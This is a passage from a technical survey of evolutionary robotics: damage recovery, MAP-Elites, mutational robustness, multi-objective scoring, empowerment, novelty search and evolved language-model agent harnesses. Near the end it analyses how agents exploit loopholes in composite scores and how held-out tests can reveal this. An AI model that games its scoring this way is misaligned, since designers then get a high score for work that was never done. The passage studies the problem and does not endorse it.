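The "physical" robot in these tests was itself simulated, so the algorithm did not have to deal with a reality gap. (In 2006, Bongard, Zykov and Lipson used a related method on a real four-legged robot.) The simulator could represent only six kinds of change: a lost body part, a heavier part, a weak motor, a faulty sensor, a jammed joint or a sloping floor. The robot did not recover significantly in any of the three situations, out of 13, that were outside this list, which included a failed neuron in the controller and a body part that had become lighter. The designer therefore needs to list the kinds of fault that could occur, even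 without knowing which one will. Each run took about four hours of computing, a long time for a robot that is losing power.

### Searching a map of gaits

In *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2015), Cully, Clune, Tarapore and Mouret enabled a robot to recover from damage without diagnosing it. Before any damage, they evolved thousands of different ways for a six-legged robot to walk. A robot with a broken leg then only had to find one of these that still worked.

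They used an algorithm called MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune described in 2015. An ordinary evolutionary algorithm looks for the best candidate overall, while MAP-Elites looks for the best candidate of each kind:

1. The designer chooses a few features that describe behaviour and divides their possible values into a grid of cells.
2. The program evaluates some random controllers. It records each one's performance and finds the cell that matches its behaviour.
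3. If the cell is empty, the controller goes in. If not, the better of the two controllers keeps the place.
4. The program picks an occupied cell at random, mutates a copy of its controller, and evaluates and places the copy in the same way.
5. It repeats step 4, often millions of times.

A slow gait that hardly uses one leg would soon disappear from an ordinary population, but here it competes only with other gaits that use the legs in the same way. It can also be an ancestor of good gaits in other cells.

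For the six-legged robot, the features were the fractions of time each foot spent on the ground. Each fraction had five levels, which gives 5^6 = 15,625 cells for the six feet. The program filled about 13,000 of them using a simulation of the undamaged robot.

After damage, the robot uses the speeds in the map as first guesses. It tries the most promising gait, measures its real speed and revises its guesses for similar gaits. Suppose the map gives gait A a speed of 0.30 metres per second, but the damaged robot manages only 0.05, an error of −0.25. Gait B has a mapped speed of 0.28 and a similarity to A of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. If we ignore measurement error, the new guess for B is 0.28 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.08. Gait C is quite unlike A, so its guess stays at 0.22 and the robot tries it next. The full method also gives some preference to gaits whose speed is still uncertain. The search stops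 when the robot finds a gait nearly as fast as the best remaining guess.

The physical robot adapted to five kinds of damage, including missing legs, usually in under two minutes. It received no diagnosis of the damage, and the map contained no data from damaged robots.

The designer has to foresee what kind of variety will be useful. The map helps only if it contains a gait that suits the damaged body, and a grid based on foot contact might offer little help against a faulty camera. The robot also has to be able to measure its own speed. Most of the time is spent before the damage, since building the map took about two weeks on a multi-core computer. After the damage, the robot needs only a few physical trials, but in each one it has to try walking on a damaged body, so the method suits robots that can stumble without serious harm.

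### Survival of the flattest

At high mutation rates, a genome's robustness to mutation can matter more than its performance.

Suppose each copy of a genome has U new mutations on average, and a fraction ν of them are neutral, meaning that they make no difference. If the number of mutations varies at random (a Poisson distribution), a copy has no harmful ones with probability exp(−U(1 − ν)). If harmful mutations also stop a copy from reproducing, a type with replication rate w grows at the rate

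growth = w × exp(−U(1 − ν)).

One type is fast but fragile, with w = 2 and ν = 0.2, and another is slower but sturdier, with w = 1.5 and ν = 0.7.

| Mutations per copy, U | Fast and fragile | Slow and sturdy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.70 | 1.41 |
| 0.58 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 1.0 | 0.90 | 1.11 |

The two are equal when 2 × exp(−0.8U) = 1.5 × exp(−0.3U), which gives U = ln(2/1.5) / 0.5 ≈ 0.58. Above that rate the slower replicator wins, because more of its offspring are intact.

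Wilke and colleagues observed this switch in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates leads to survival of the flattest* (2001). They evolved 40 pairs of populations of self-copying programs. The two populations in each pair had the same ancestor, but one mutated at four times the rate of the other. In 12 pairs, the main type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as its counterpart. When the two types in each of these 12 pairs competed at a range of mutation rates, the faster type always won at low rates and the slower one at high rates. "Flattest" comes from picturing fitness as a landscape. The slower type is on a lower but flatter hill, so a small step in any direction lowers its fitness only slightly.

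Mutation rates in robot experiments can be high enough for this to matter. Reil and Husbands, for example, used about one mutation per genome. However, many evolutionary algorithms copy their best candidates unchanged into the next generation, which protects fast but fragile genomes and weakens selection for flatness.

A high mutation rate automatically favours genomes that tolerate mutation, so the designer does not have to foresee which mutations will occur. Without mutations, however, agents with these genomes perform worse than agents with more fragile ones. Wilke and colleagues tested only changes to the genome, so their results do not show that these agents would also tolerate a broken leg.

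### Measuring what mutations do

A genome can also be too robust to mutation. If no mutation ever changed how a robot walked, evolution could not adapt it to a new situation. A population needs mutations that change behaviour without ruining performance. Tarapore and Mouret (2015), in *Evolvability signatures of generative encodings*, proposed measuring both effects by mutating an evolved controller many times and plotting how much each mutant's behaviour changed and how well it still performed.

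The first number is the relative change in fitness,

f₁ = (F′ − F) / F,

where F is the parent's fitness and F′ the mutant's. If the parent walks 2 metres and the mutant 1.5, f₁ is −0.25. A value near −1 means that the mutation destroyed the ability to walk.

The second number measures how different the mutant's behaviour is. For a six-legged robot, the program records which feet touch the ground at each time step, as a list B of zeros and ones for the parent and B′ for the mutant. Then

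f₂ = 1 − I(B, B′) / max(H(B), H(B′)).

H is the entropy of a list, a measure of how unpredictable its entries are, and I is the information the two lists share. If the mutant walks exactly like its parent, f₂ is 0. If the parent's footfalls provide no information about the mutant's, f₂ is 1. A mutant that lifted every foot whenever its parent put it down would also get 0, even though it walks differently, because each gait perfectly predicts the other.

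The plot of f₁ against f₂ is the evolvability signature. Tarapore and Mouret used it to compare five encodings, which are ways of turning a genome into a controller. In a direct encoding, each gene sets one number in the controller, while in a generative encoding one gene can affect many. They found that the signatures predicted how many generations the robots needed to adapt to damage. The encoding with the best signature was also always the quickest to recover an effective gait. In that encoding, a small evolved unit produces one cycle of movement each time it receives a trigger. The comparison covered only five encodings, so it is a limited test of the prediction.

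A signature can help a designer choose an encoding before knowing what will break, but it does not make a robot more robust. Producing a signature requires many extra evaluations of mutants, and the designer has to decide how to describe behaviour.

### Controllers that develop

Animals grow from an egg, and some researchers hope that controllers built through a similar process will be more robust. *The Cost of Becoming* (Saad Saoud, 2026) tested this on a simulated walking robot, comparing a direct encoding with a developmental one. In the developmental encoding, the genome sets the starting state of a group of simulated cells, which interact over several steps to form the controller. A third encoding transformed the genome in a single step. All three used genomes and controllers of 34 numbers and the same mutation and selection rules. Each encoding had 30 runs, started from matched sets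 of genomes.

| Median result | Direct | Developmental |
|---|---|---|
| Best final fitness | 1.61 | 1.48 |
| Diversity of the final population | 2.03 | 3.08 |
| Mutants that remained viable | 91% | 65% |
| Crossover offspring that remained viable | 99.7% | 76% |
| Fitness lost when part of the finished controller failed | 0.49 | 0.36 |

The difference in final fitness was not statistically significant. Development made the population more varied, but it also made mutations and crossover more damaging, because small changes to the genome passed through several rounds of interaction and could produce quite different controllers. Crossover between two good parents typically produced offspring with fitness 0.77 below the parents' average, compared with 0.16 for the direct encoding.

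Yet the developmental controllers held up somewhat better when part of them failed, so the encoding that was less robust to genetic changes was more robust to this kind of damage. The timing of damage mattered even more. When Saad Saoud set three cells to zero early in development, the finished controller lost almost no fitness (0.001). The same damage near the end of development reduced its fitness by 1.39. The steps that follow early damage reduce its effect, but he does not call this repair because nothing in the process detects or replaces the lost cells.

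A designer who uses a developmental encoding does not have to list possible faults, but the protection is strongest during development, so a robot that breaks a leg in use benefits less. Building each controller this way also took about 3,000 arithmetic operations, while the direct encoding needed none.

The developmental encoding may have done poorly under mutation partly because both encodings had mutations of the same size. Development amplifies mutations, so smaller ones might suit it better. Saad Saoud suggests that developmental encodings may need their own rules for mutation and mating. His results come from one simulated task and one developmental process, so the trade-off could differ with other designs.

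## How can a whole agent be scored instead of one task?

A designer who wants robots that do a task and stay in working order has two measurements for each robot. The rule that uses these measurements to choose which robots to copy can matter as much as the measurements themselves.

### Four agents under different rules

Suppose a program has tested four agents and recorded each one's task score, out of 100, and survival rate, the share of trials the agent finished in working order.

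| Agent | Task score | Survival rate | Product | Sum, equal weights | Sum, task counts three times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0.20 | 20 | 0.60 | **0.80** |
| B | 70 | 0.90 | **63** | **0.80** | 0.75 |
| C | 50 | 0.95 | 47.5 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| D | 60 | 0.85 | 51 | 0.73 | 0.66 |

The two sums use the task score divided by 100, so that both measures run from 0 to 1, and weights that add up to 1. If w is the weight on the task, an agent's total is

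w × task + (1 − w) × survival.

Agent A has the best score when the weight w is above 0.7, C when w is below 0.2, and B in between. At w = 0.75, as in the last column, the designer would breed from A, which breaks down in four trials out of five.

The result also depends on how the designer scales the measures. If the designer doesn't divide the task score by 100, survival can add at most one point to a total of about a hundred, and A wins easily even with equal weights. Another common method rescales each measure so that the worst candidate in the current population gets 0 and the best gets 1. If the task counts twice as much as survival, B beats A by 0.77 to 0.73 on the fixed scale, but A beats B by 0.67 to 0.58 after rescaling.

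Multiplying the two measures avoids the problem of units, because changing the units of the task score changes every product by the same factor. If a robot that breaks down loses everything it has collected, the product is also the average amount the robot brings home. But the product still has weights built in, since a 10% change in the task score counts as much as a 10% change in survival. A designer who wants a different weighting can raise one measure to a power. A would overtake B if the task score were raised to a power above about 4.2.

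A threshold makes survival a requirement. If the designer rejects every agent with a survival rate below 0.8 and ranks the rest by task score, A is rejected and B wins. B wins at any threshold above 0.2 and up to 0.9, but at 0.92 only C passes.

A score can also put one measure first and use the other mainly to break ties. Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014), in *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics*, did this with robots that had to share a single charging station. They scored each group by

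(s + ē/e_max) / (1 + N),

where s is the number of survivors, ē the average energy level, e_max the most energy a robot can hold, and N the size of the group. The energy term can never exceed 1, so in any one trial an extra survivor is worth at least as much as any gain in energy.

Pareto selection compares agents without combining their scores into a total. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux used it to find controllers that transfer to real robots. B dominates D because it has a higher task score and survival rate. No agent dominates A, B or C, so these three form the Pareto front. The designer does not have to choose weights before the run, but A is still on the front, and someone has to decide whether to use it.

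Trying many weights does not always find the whole front. Suppose a fifth agent, E, had a task score of 80 and a survival rate of 0.5. No other agent dominates E, but no weight would give it the highest weighted sum. At w = 0.7, for example, A and B both score 0.76 and E scores 0.71. A designer who would accept moderate survival in exchange for more work could find E by Pareto selection but not by adjusting weights.

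### Pareto selection on three robot tasks

Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, compared these approaches on simulated robots. They ran the same evolutionary algorithm 20 times per condition, changing only how it evaluated and selected candidates. Their Pareto version favoured sets of candidates that dominate a large region of the space of possible scores. Of the four agents above, D is the only one whose removal would not shrink that region.

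The first task was to drive round a looping maze with both left and right turns. One condition used almost the same score as Floreano and Mondada's Khepera experiment, a product of fast, straight driving and distance from obstacles. Trianni and López-Ibáñez then split this score into separate measures of driving and distance from obstacles, and tried weighted sums with five different weights as well as Pareto selection.

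Selection on the product worked well by its own standard: it produced robots that combined high speed with distance from obstacles more often than Pareto selection did. But all its best robots avoided walls by turning quickly on the spot, always in the same direction. They therefore didn't have to work out which way the corridor went, but they got trapped in part of the maze, and none covered as much as 20% of the whole maze.

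The results of the weighted sums were very sensitive to the weights. A weight of 0.2 on driving produced robots that stayed away from walls but went nowhere. Weights of 0.6 and 0.8 produced robots that drove fast but did not avoid obstacles. Weights of 0.4 and 0.5 produced robots that did both, but few of them explored well.

Pareto selection also produced both kinds of useless robot, but many of its robots followed the walls. These wall-followers were slower but covered much more of the maze. Neither measure included coverage, although the designers wanted it. Pareto selection kept enough different behaviours for them to find a good one when they measured coverage afterwards.

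In the second task, ten robots had to move as a flock. There is no obvious formula for flocking, so Trianni and López-Ibáñez used the distance the group's centre moved and the robots' closeness to that centre at the end as proxies. For most combinations of movement and closeness, a run with Pareto selection was at least 60 percentage points more likely to match or beat them than a run with an equally weighted sum. The weighted sums often produced a tight group that stood still, in some runs even when movement had a weight of 0.8. Staying together is easy for robots that don't move, and a group that starts to move risks losing closeness before it gains much distance. Pareto selection produced reasonably good flocks in every run.

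The third task used a second measure only to help the search. Six robots had to switch off 18 beacons, and a beacon went off only when enough robots were within 25 centimetres of it at the same time. One approach used a single score, the share of beacons switched off, and the other also measured the share of beacons that each robot visited. When a beacon needed two robots, both approaches did about equally well. When it needed three, most runs with the single score made no progress for many generations because every candidate scored zero, while every run with the second measure found a suitable solution.

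Trianni and López-Ibáñez conclude that Pareto selection is better when the designer does not know in advance what the score should look like. If a good score is already available, a single-score search is more focused and can do slightly better. In an earlier study, Capi (2007) compared Pareto selection with weighted averages on a robot that had to guard another while collecting objects. He found no significant difference in performance, although running the single-score algorithm once for each weight took more computing.

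Pareto selection also becomes less useful as the number of measures grows. If two candidates get random, independent scores on two measures, the chance that one dominates the other is one in two. With ten measures, it is one in 512. Almost every candidate is then on the Pareto front, which leaves little basis for choosing between them.

### How long a robot lasts and how fast it works

A designer can also build survival into the definition of a robot's fitness. Nguyen, Rodriguez Curras and colleagues (2025), in *Mutualisms as a framework for multi-robot collaboration*, borrow the definition from ecology, where an animal's fitness depends on how long it lives and how many offspring it has. They replace offspring with completed tasks:

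longevity L = E₀ / (E_move + E_switch)

task rate T = ρ / t

fitness F = L × T.

E₀ is the energy in a full battery, E_move is the energy a robot uses to drive, and E_switch is the energy it uses to start and stop cooperating with another robot. The robot reaches ρ goals in t seconds.

They tested the definition on two small robots. The "rabbit" moved quickly and used little energy on areas marked as land, and the "turtle" did the same on areas marked as water. Driving a metre on the wrong terrain used ten times as much energy. The robots could travel alone, or one could carry the other, which was simulated by driving close together with one in the lead. When the terrain seldom changed, cooperation raised the longevity, task rate and fitness of both robots on average. When land and water alternated often, the robots had to swap roles so many times that travelling alone was better.

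Nguyen and colleagues describe fitness as the number of tasks a robot completes in its lifetime. That number is L × ρ, where L is the number of times the battery could power the same journey. But their formula also divides by the journey time, t, which penalises slow robots a second time. Suppose one robot reaches a goal in 20 seconds using 10 joules, and another takes 50 seconds and uses 5 joules. On their 37,800-joule battery, the first could reach 3,780 goals and the second 7,560, yet the formula gives the first a fitness of 189 and the second only 151. The mismatch disappears if every journey takes the same time, or if L is the robot's working life in seconds.

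This experiment used fitness to compare ways of working and involved no evolution, so it provides no evidence about what robots would evolve if the formula were used to select their parents. Nguyen and colleagues also accept that the two parts need not count equally. Completing the task is sometimes worth losing the robot, but in other cases keeping the robot matters more than how much it does.

MONEE left survival to the environment instead of scoring it. *An Evolving Ecosystems Approach to Generating Complex Agent Behaviour* (Pichler and Cañamero, 2007) describes a different approach, in which each simulated agent has a neural network with one output that controls how much energy it spends on reproduction. The stronger the output, the more energy moves from the agent's own supply into a separate store. When the store reaches a threshold, the program places a mutated copy of the agent nearby.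 An agent may starve if it puts too much into the store, and it has no offspring if it puts in too little. Each offspring also competes with its parent for food.

This system has no overall score, but the rule for reproduction is still a design choice. Pichler and Cañamero write that a poor choice could again lead evolution to optimise a single aspect. Their agents also have no task to do for a user, so a designer who wanted useful work from them would have to add one.

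### Testing agents on tasks they have not seen

Besides survival, a task score can omit general capacity, which is an agent's ability on tasks other than those it was selected on. The obvious way to measure this is to give the agent a battery of new tasks. The designer then has to combine scores that aren't directly comparable, since 40 on one task may be harder to get than 400 on another. The designer can make them comparable by rescaling each task's scores to run from 0 to 1, or by counting how often one agent beats another.

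Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, use agents' different goals to test one another. Each member of their population is a pair, consisting of a reward function written as a short program and a policy, meaning a controller trained to earn that reward. Only the reward functions evolve. In each generation, the system works as follows:

1. It trains a new policy for each new reward function. Policies from earlier generations stay as they are.
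2. It tests every policy under every reward function. The results form a table called the cross-fitness matrix, in which the entry F[i, j] is the score of policy i under reward function j.
3. It keeps a pair only if the policy does better on its own reward function than every other policy, and better than random actions.
4. A language model, the Planner, reads the results, chooses parents and describes what new reward functions should encourage. A second one, the Mutator, writes them as code.

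Here is an invented example with three policies, all of which do better than random actions on their own reward functions.

| | Reward 1: speed | Reward 2: jump height | Reward 3: time upright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | 2 | 30 |
| Policy 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| Policy 3 | 3 | 1 | 25 |

Policies 1 and 2 are the best at what they trained for, so their pairs survive. Policy 3 trained to stay upright, but policy 1 stays upright longer, so the third pair disappears. If we rescale each column from 0 to 1, the averages for the three policies are 0.71, 0.38 and 0.17. These averages are a simple measure of general capacity, but Habitats does not select for them. Policy 1 survives because it is the fastest, and its ability to stay upright only eliminates the third pair.

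This happened in one run on a simulated card game. A policy trained on arithmetic patterns also did well on several other objectives and eliminated some specialists. The population was less varied until the Planner and Mutator produced new kinds of objective.

To measure variety, Bolouri and colleagues compare the rows of the rescaled table. Two policies with the same pattern of strengths have a distance of 0, and two with no strengths in common have a distance of 1. The average distance between the three policies above is about 0.70. Across the card game and three simulated moving bodies, the final average distance was 0.38 for Habitats, 0.22 for a version without the Planner, and 0.16 for a version that wrote each reward function from scratch. But each version generated its own reward functions, so these averages come from different tests. Bolouri and colleagues acknowledge that the averages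 describe variety within each population and do not measure behaviour on a common scale.

The researchers therefore also tested all three versions on the same ten card tasks, which they had fixed before evolution began. For each version, they drew 15 surviving policies at random and froze them. They then trained a controller to switch between the 15, and compared it with a policy trained from scratch on the same task for 20,000 episodes. After 10,000 episodes, the controller using the Habitats policies won 62% of the comparisons. The figure was 53% for the version without the Planner and 47% for the version with reward functions written from scratch.

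This is evidence that the more varied population was also more useful for new tasks. But it comes from only three runs of each version, and all ten tasks belong to the card game the policies evolved in. The comparison with training from scratch also leaves out the computation needed to evolve the policies, which is only worthwhile if people reuse them for many tasks. The test also measured a collection of policies, so a single policy from it might do poorly on its own.

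### A score that covers every environment

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter took the idea of a battery to its limit in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and their formula covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all computable environments μ.

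- **π** is the agent, which chooses an action on the basis of everything that has happened so far.
- **μ** is an environment, which responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and gets a reward if it is right.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that agent π can expect in environment μ. Environments in which the total could exceed 1 do not count.
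- **K(μ)** is the complexity of the environment, measured by the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

There are infinitely many environments, so the sum cannot give them all the same positive weight. Legg and Hutter give more weight to simpler ones. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 2^(−10), or about one in a thousand. One that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million.

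No computer can calculate this score exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and an agent may go on collecting reward in each environment forever. K is also a problem, because confirming that a program is the shortest description of an environment requires ruling out every shorter program, and no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call the measure "only asymptotically computable". A calculation can approach the value, but turning the measure into a practical test is not straightforward.

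The weights, which Legg and Hutter base on Occam's razor (preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data), are also open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their attempt to relate intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects this justification for the weights. The length of the shortest program, and so the weight, also depends on the programming language. A particular robot's arena, with its walls, friction and sensor noise, might take thousands of bits to describe, so the robot's performance there would hardly affect its score.

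Legg and Hutter also had to decide how to value reward over time. One agent might quickly find a way to earn 0.9 per step, while another earns 0.2 per step for 80 steps as it explores and then 1.0 per step. After 100 steps the first is ahead by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 steps the second is ahead by 936 to 900. A discount rate would decide between them, but someone would have to choose the rate. Legg and Hutter instead cap the total reward, so each environment can have its own balance between early and late rewards, and choosing the list of environments includes choosing those balances.

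### Empowerment

Empowerment is one score that needs no task. It measures how much an agent can influence what it will later sense. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the idea with a corkscrew, which most people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open. Having more options makes an organism better prepared, and the paper proposes preparedness as a stand-in for its future chances of surviving and reproducing.

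The formula treats the world as a communication channel from the agent's actions to its sensors. For an agent in state s that looks n steps ahead,

empowerment(s) = max I(Aⁿ; S′ | s).

Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions, and S′ is the sensor reading after the last one. I is the mutual information between them, the number of bits of information the reading gives about the actions. The maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions at random, so the formula measures what the agent could do rather than what it does.

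*Accelerating Empowerment Computation with UCT Tree Search* (2018) explains that when the outcome of every action is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can reach. Suppose a robot on a grid senses its own position. At each step it can stay still or move one square north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves it in place.

| Robot's position | Squares within 1 step | Empowerment | Squares within 2 steps | Empowerment |
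|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Corner of a large room | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |
| End of a narrow corridor | 2 | 1 bit | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Walled in | 1 | 0 bits | 1 | 0 bits |

A robot that maximises empowerment typically compares the states it could reach next and moves to the one with the most empowerment. Here it would leave corridors and corners for open floor. It would also avoid running out of power, because a robot with a flat battery cannot change anything it senses. Salge and colleagues treat zero empowerment as equivalent to death, so the designer does not have to add a separate drive to stay operational.

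A robot's empowerment depends on both how many squares it can reach and how well it can control which one it reaches. On a floor so slippery that its commands make no difference, a robot might end up anywhere, but its empowerment would be zero.

The choice of sensors can change the result completely. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) describes a sensor as selecting which parts of the future state the agent seeks to control. If the grid robot senses only how far east it is, it has zero empowerment in a narrow north-south corridor, even though it can move freely north and south. The number of steps also matters, and looking further ahead takes much more computation. With five actions, there are 25 two-step sequences but nearly 10 million ten-step sequences. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments*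 (2021) notes that researchers often have to use an approximation.

Empowerment can replace a survival score, but maximising it does not ensure that a robot does its task. A robot that has reached the middle of the room can stay there with all its options open and never collect anything. Salge and colleagues say that research had not yet shown conclusively that organisms behave as if they maximised empowerment, or that evolution tends to increase it. They suggest testing the claim about evolution by evolving agents for other goals and checking whether their empowerment rises.

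### Novelty search

Novelty search scores each candidate by how much its behaviour differs from behaviour the program has already seen. The designer describes behaviour as a list of numbers, such as the coordinates of the place where a robot ends its trial. The score is then

novelty(x) = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours.

The neighbours come from the current population and from an archive of earlier candidates. If k is 2 and the two nearest robots finished 1 metre and 3 metres away, the novelty is 2. A behaviour scores less as it becomes common, so the population keeps shifting to new behaviours.

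Lehman and Stanley's best-known test of novelty search, from 2011, used simulated robots in two mazes. The ordinary score rewarded robots for finishing close to the goal. The mazes were deceptive because dead ends ran close to the goal, while the route that reached it led away at first. In the harder maze, selecting for closeness solved the problem in 3 of 40 runs, and choosing parents at random solved it in 4. Novelty search ignored the goal when selecting parents and succeeded in 39. Once many robots had finished in the dead ends, novelty search gave little reward for finishing there, so it favoured robots that ended up elsewhere.

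Novelty search worked well partly because its measure of behaviour suited the problem. A walled maze has a limited number of places where a robot can finish, and one of them is the goal. Gomes and colleagues warn that the method can do poorly if the description of behaviour allows a vast number of possibilities or includes details unrelated to the task. A robot could then keep being scored as novel indefinitely by varying its wheel speeds. MAP-Elites and evolvability signatures also require the designer to choose a description of behaviour.

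Gomes and Christensen (2013), in *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, tried to reduce the designer's influence by comparing robots on their raw sensor and motor values. In two tasks for groups of robots, this produced solutions as good as those from behaviour descriptions written for each task. But they selected on a weighted sum of novelty and ordinary fitness, so selection still depended on the task score. Gomes and colleagues later derived descriptions from a formal list of the objects in the task. They gave more weight to features statistically related to fitness, so this method also used the task score.

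Novelty may be more useful as one stage of selection than as a complete score. *Evolvability, Environments, Embodiment, & Emergence in Robotics* (Frontiers in Robotics and AI, 2018) summarises an argument by Lehman, Wilder and Stanley that selecting for performance reduces the variation in a population, while selecting for difference restores it. Alternating between the two can combine local improvement with wider exploration.

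### Is a composite score just another score?

The main objection to all these methods is that each one replaces a faulty specification with a longer one. Weighted sums need weights and scales, and products have weights built in. A battery includes only the tasks its designer thought of. Universal intelligence depends on the choice of programming language, empowerment on the choice of sensors, and novelty on how behaviour is described. In Trianni and López-Ibáñez's maze, changing a weight from 0.5 to 0.6 was enough to produce robots that no longer avoided walls.

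A composite score can also have loopholes. Suppose the grid robot finds a panel of ten lights and can switch any one of them at each step. Looking ten steps ahead, it can produce 2^10 = 1,024 patterns, which gives it at least 10 bits of empowerment if it can see the lights. On open floor far from the panel, it could reach 221 squares, or about 7.8 bits. The robot would therefore score higher by staying near the panel, although few people would call that being prepared.

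Qualities that the composite score omits can still decline, as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem. For example, adding survival to a task score protects the robot's survival but not the people who share a corridor with it.

The objection is correct, but some specifications are still better than others. Designers can limit the damage by testing agents on measures that are not used in selection. Exploiting a loophole in the training score is unlikely to also raise the score on a different test, so a large gap between the two may mean that an agent has found one. Designers can also impose some requirements separately, so that an agent cannot make up for failing them by doing well elsewhere.

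The experiments support using separate tests, because in both cases the separate test changed which method looked best. Trianni and López-Ibáñez's product score did not show that its winners were stuck in one part of the maze, but measuring coverage afterwards did. In the card game, Habitats without the Planner had the highest average score across generations for how well policies did on their own reward functions, but it did worse than the full system on the ten new tasks.

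These tests detected a problem after evolution had finished but did not prevent it. They work only while they remain separate from selection. If a designer keeps changing the score until the winners pass the ten new tasks, those tasks have become part of selection, and the designer needs new ones. Someone also has to choose what to test, and a coverage test would not have revealed a robot that scraped the paint off the walls.

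The case for separate requirements is mostly theoretical. Suppose agent A finds a loophole that raises its task score from 100 to 1,000, while its survival rate stays at 0.2. The product of its task score and survival rate rises to 200, above B's 63, and its equally weighted sum is also higher. A survival threshold of 0.8 still excludes it. The threshold gives no protection if the loophole is in the survival measure, for example if a robot counts as surviving when it never leaves its charger. Trianni and López-Ibáñez did not include thresholds in their comparison, so they did not test how well thresholds work in an evolving population.

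Thresholds have a weakness, because selection stops favouring survival once an agent has passed. If the task and survival conflict, the population is likely to drift down to the threshold and stay there. Luck then has a large effect on which agents pass. With a threshold of 0.8 and ten trials, an agent that really survives 70% of the time has a 38% chance of passing. With 100 trials, its chance falls to about 2%, but a population of 50 would then need 5,000 survival trials per generation, which is practical only in simulation.

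## Do evolved language-model agents have the same weaknesses?

A language model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers add software, called a harness, that gives it instructions, lets it run commands, stores notes for it and controls the order of its actions. Several research groups now evolve the harness and leave the model unchanged. A program makes altered copies of the harness, scores each on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with automatic checks) and keeps the better ones.

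The harness serves as the genome. A language model usually mutates it by reading the records of earlier runs and writing a change that might fix what went wrong, so the mutations are not random. As with GenProg, the score comes from tests.

### One system, step by step

Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *DarwinX*, evolved the harness of Monet, an agent that belongs to the software company Salesforce. Each round works as follows:

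1. **Parent selection.** Every harness tried so far stays in an archive. The program usually picks the confirmed harness whose line of descent has gained the most in total, and otherwise picks more widely.
2. **Evidence.** The program looks at a failed run, a stronger solver's successful run, or the difference between the agent's own successes and failures on one task.
3. **Mutation.** It adds something to the harness, such as an instruction or a tool, to solve a task that the parent fails.
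4. **Evaluation.** The agent attempts each test task several times with the new harness.
5. **Admission.** The child must gain more than it loses overall, and its losses must stay within a set tolerance. A verifier agent also reads the evidence and can reject it.
6. **Re-testing.** Before the child can become a parent, the agent makes fresh attempts at tasks that its ancestors had already solved.

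The program can also merge harnesses that solve different tasks. It keeps the merged version only if that version solves everything its parents solved.

For the admission rule, let Δ_t be the child's success rate on task t minus the parent's. The net gain g is the sum of all the Δ_t, and the regression R is the sum of the losses alone. A child needs g > 0 and R ≤ δ, where δ is the tolerance. Here is an invented example with five attempts per task:

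| Task | Parent | Child | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.6 | +0.2 |
| D | 0 | 0.6 | +0.6 |

The net gain is 0.6 and the regression is 0.2, so the child passes if δ is 0.25 but fails if δ is 0.1, even though its average is better than its parent's. Since the rule compares a child only with its parent, each generation could lose a little more. Re-testing the tasks that the ancestors solved guards against this.

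On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that an agent performs by typing commands, the evolved harness raised the success rate from 75.5% to 83.2% with the same model, but the harness had evolved on these same tasks. Of the 88 tasks that Zhang and colleagues could compare, results improved on 36, stayed the same on 43 and got worse on 9.

In another experiment, they evolved a harness on 94 tasks and held out 41 others. The score on the training tasks used for screening rose from 0.505 to a perfect 1.000. The agent solved 28 of the 41 held-out tasks, compared with 25 before evolution, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.45).

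The best evidence that such gains can carry over comes from a third experiment, with an agent that operates web applications. The agent evolved on 300 artificial tasks scored by a language model and was then tested on 1,260 different tasks scored by automatic checks. Its success rate rose from 43.5% to 93.0%, counting any run that broke the rules as a failure. The program merged harnesses several times during this experiment but rejected every result, so the gains came from descent without merging.

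### Champions against their starting agents

In *Beneath the Surface*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the champion of an evolutionary run is better than the agent it started from. They applied four evolutionary methods to two harnesses, MiniSWE and Codex, on 97 banking tasks and on the 89 tasks of an earlier version of Terminal-Bench. This produced 16 champions, all running on the same model. Every champion and every starting agent attempted each task eight times.

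Eleven champions had a higher average success rate than their starting agents, by 0.8 to 6.6 percentage points. The other five scored 0.8 to 2.2 points lower. Each of these drops is smaller than two standard errors, estimated from the variation between passes, so the five champions may be no worse than their starting agents. Still, the five evolutionary runs that produced them used their whole budget without a measurable gain.

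The table shows five of the sixteen. A task counts as gained if the starting agent failed all eight attempts and the champion succeeded at least once, and as lost in the opposite case.

| Method, harness and benchmark | Success rate, start to champion | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Change in running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AHE, MiniSWE, banking | 27.4% to 32.9% | 15 | 4 | +15% |
| HyperAgents, MiniSWE, banking | 27.4% to 32.6% | 13 | 10 | +6% |
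| A-Evolve, Codex, banking | 30.3% to 28.1% | 9 | 8 | −4% |
| AHE, MiniSWE, terminal | 65.9% to 70.2% | 4 | 3 | −18% |
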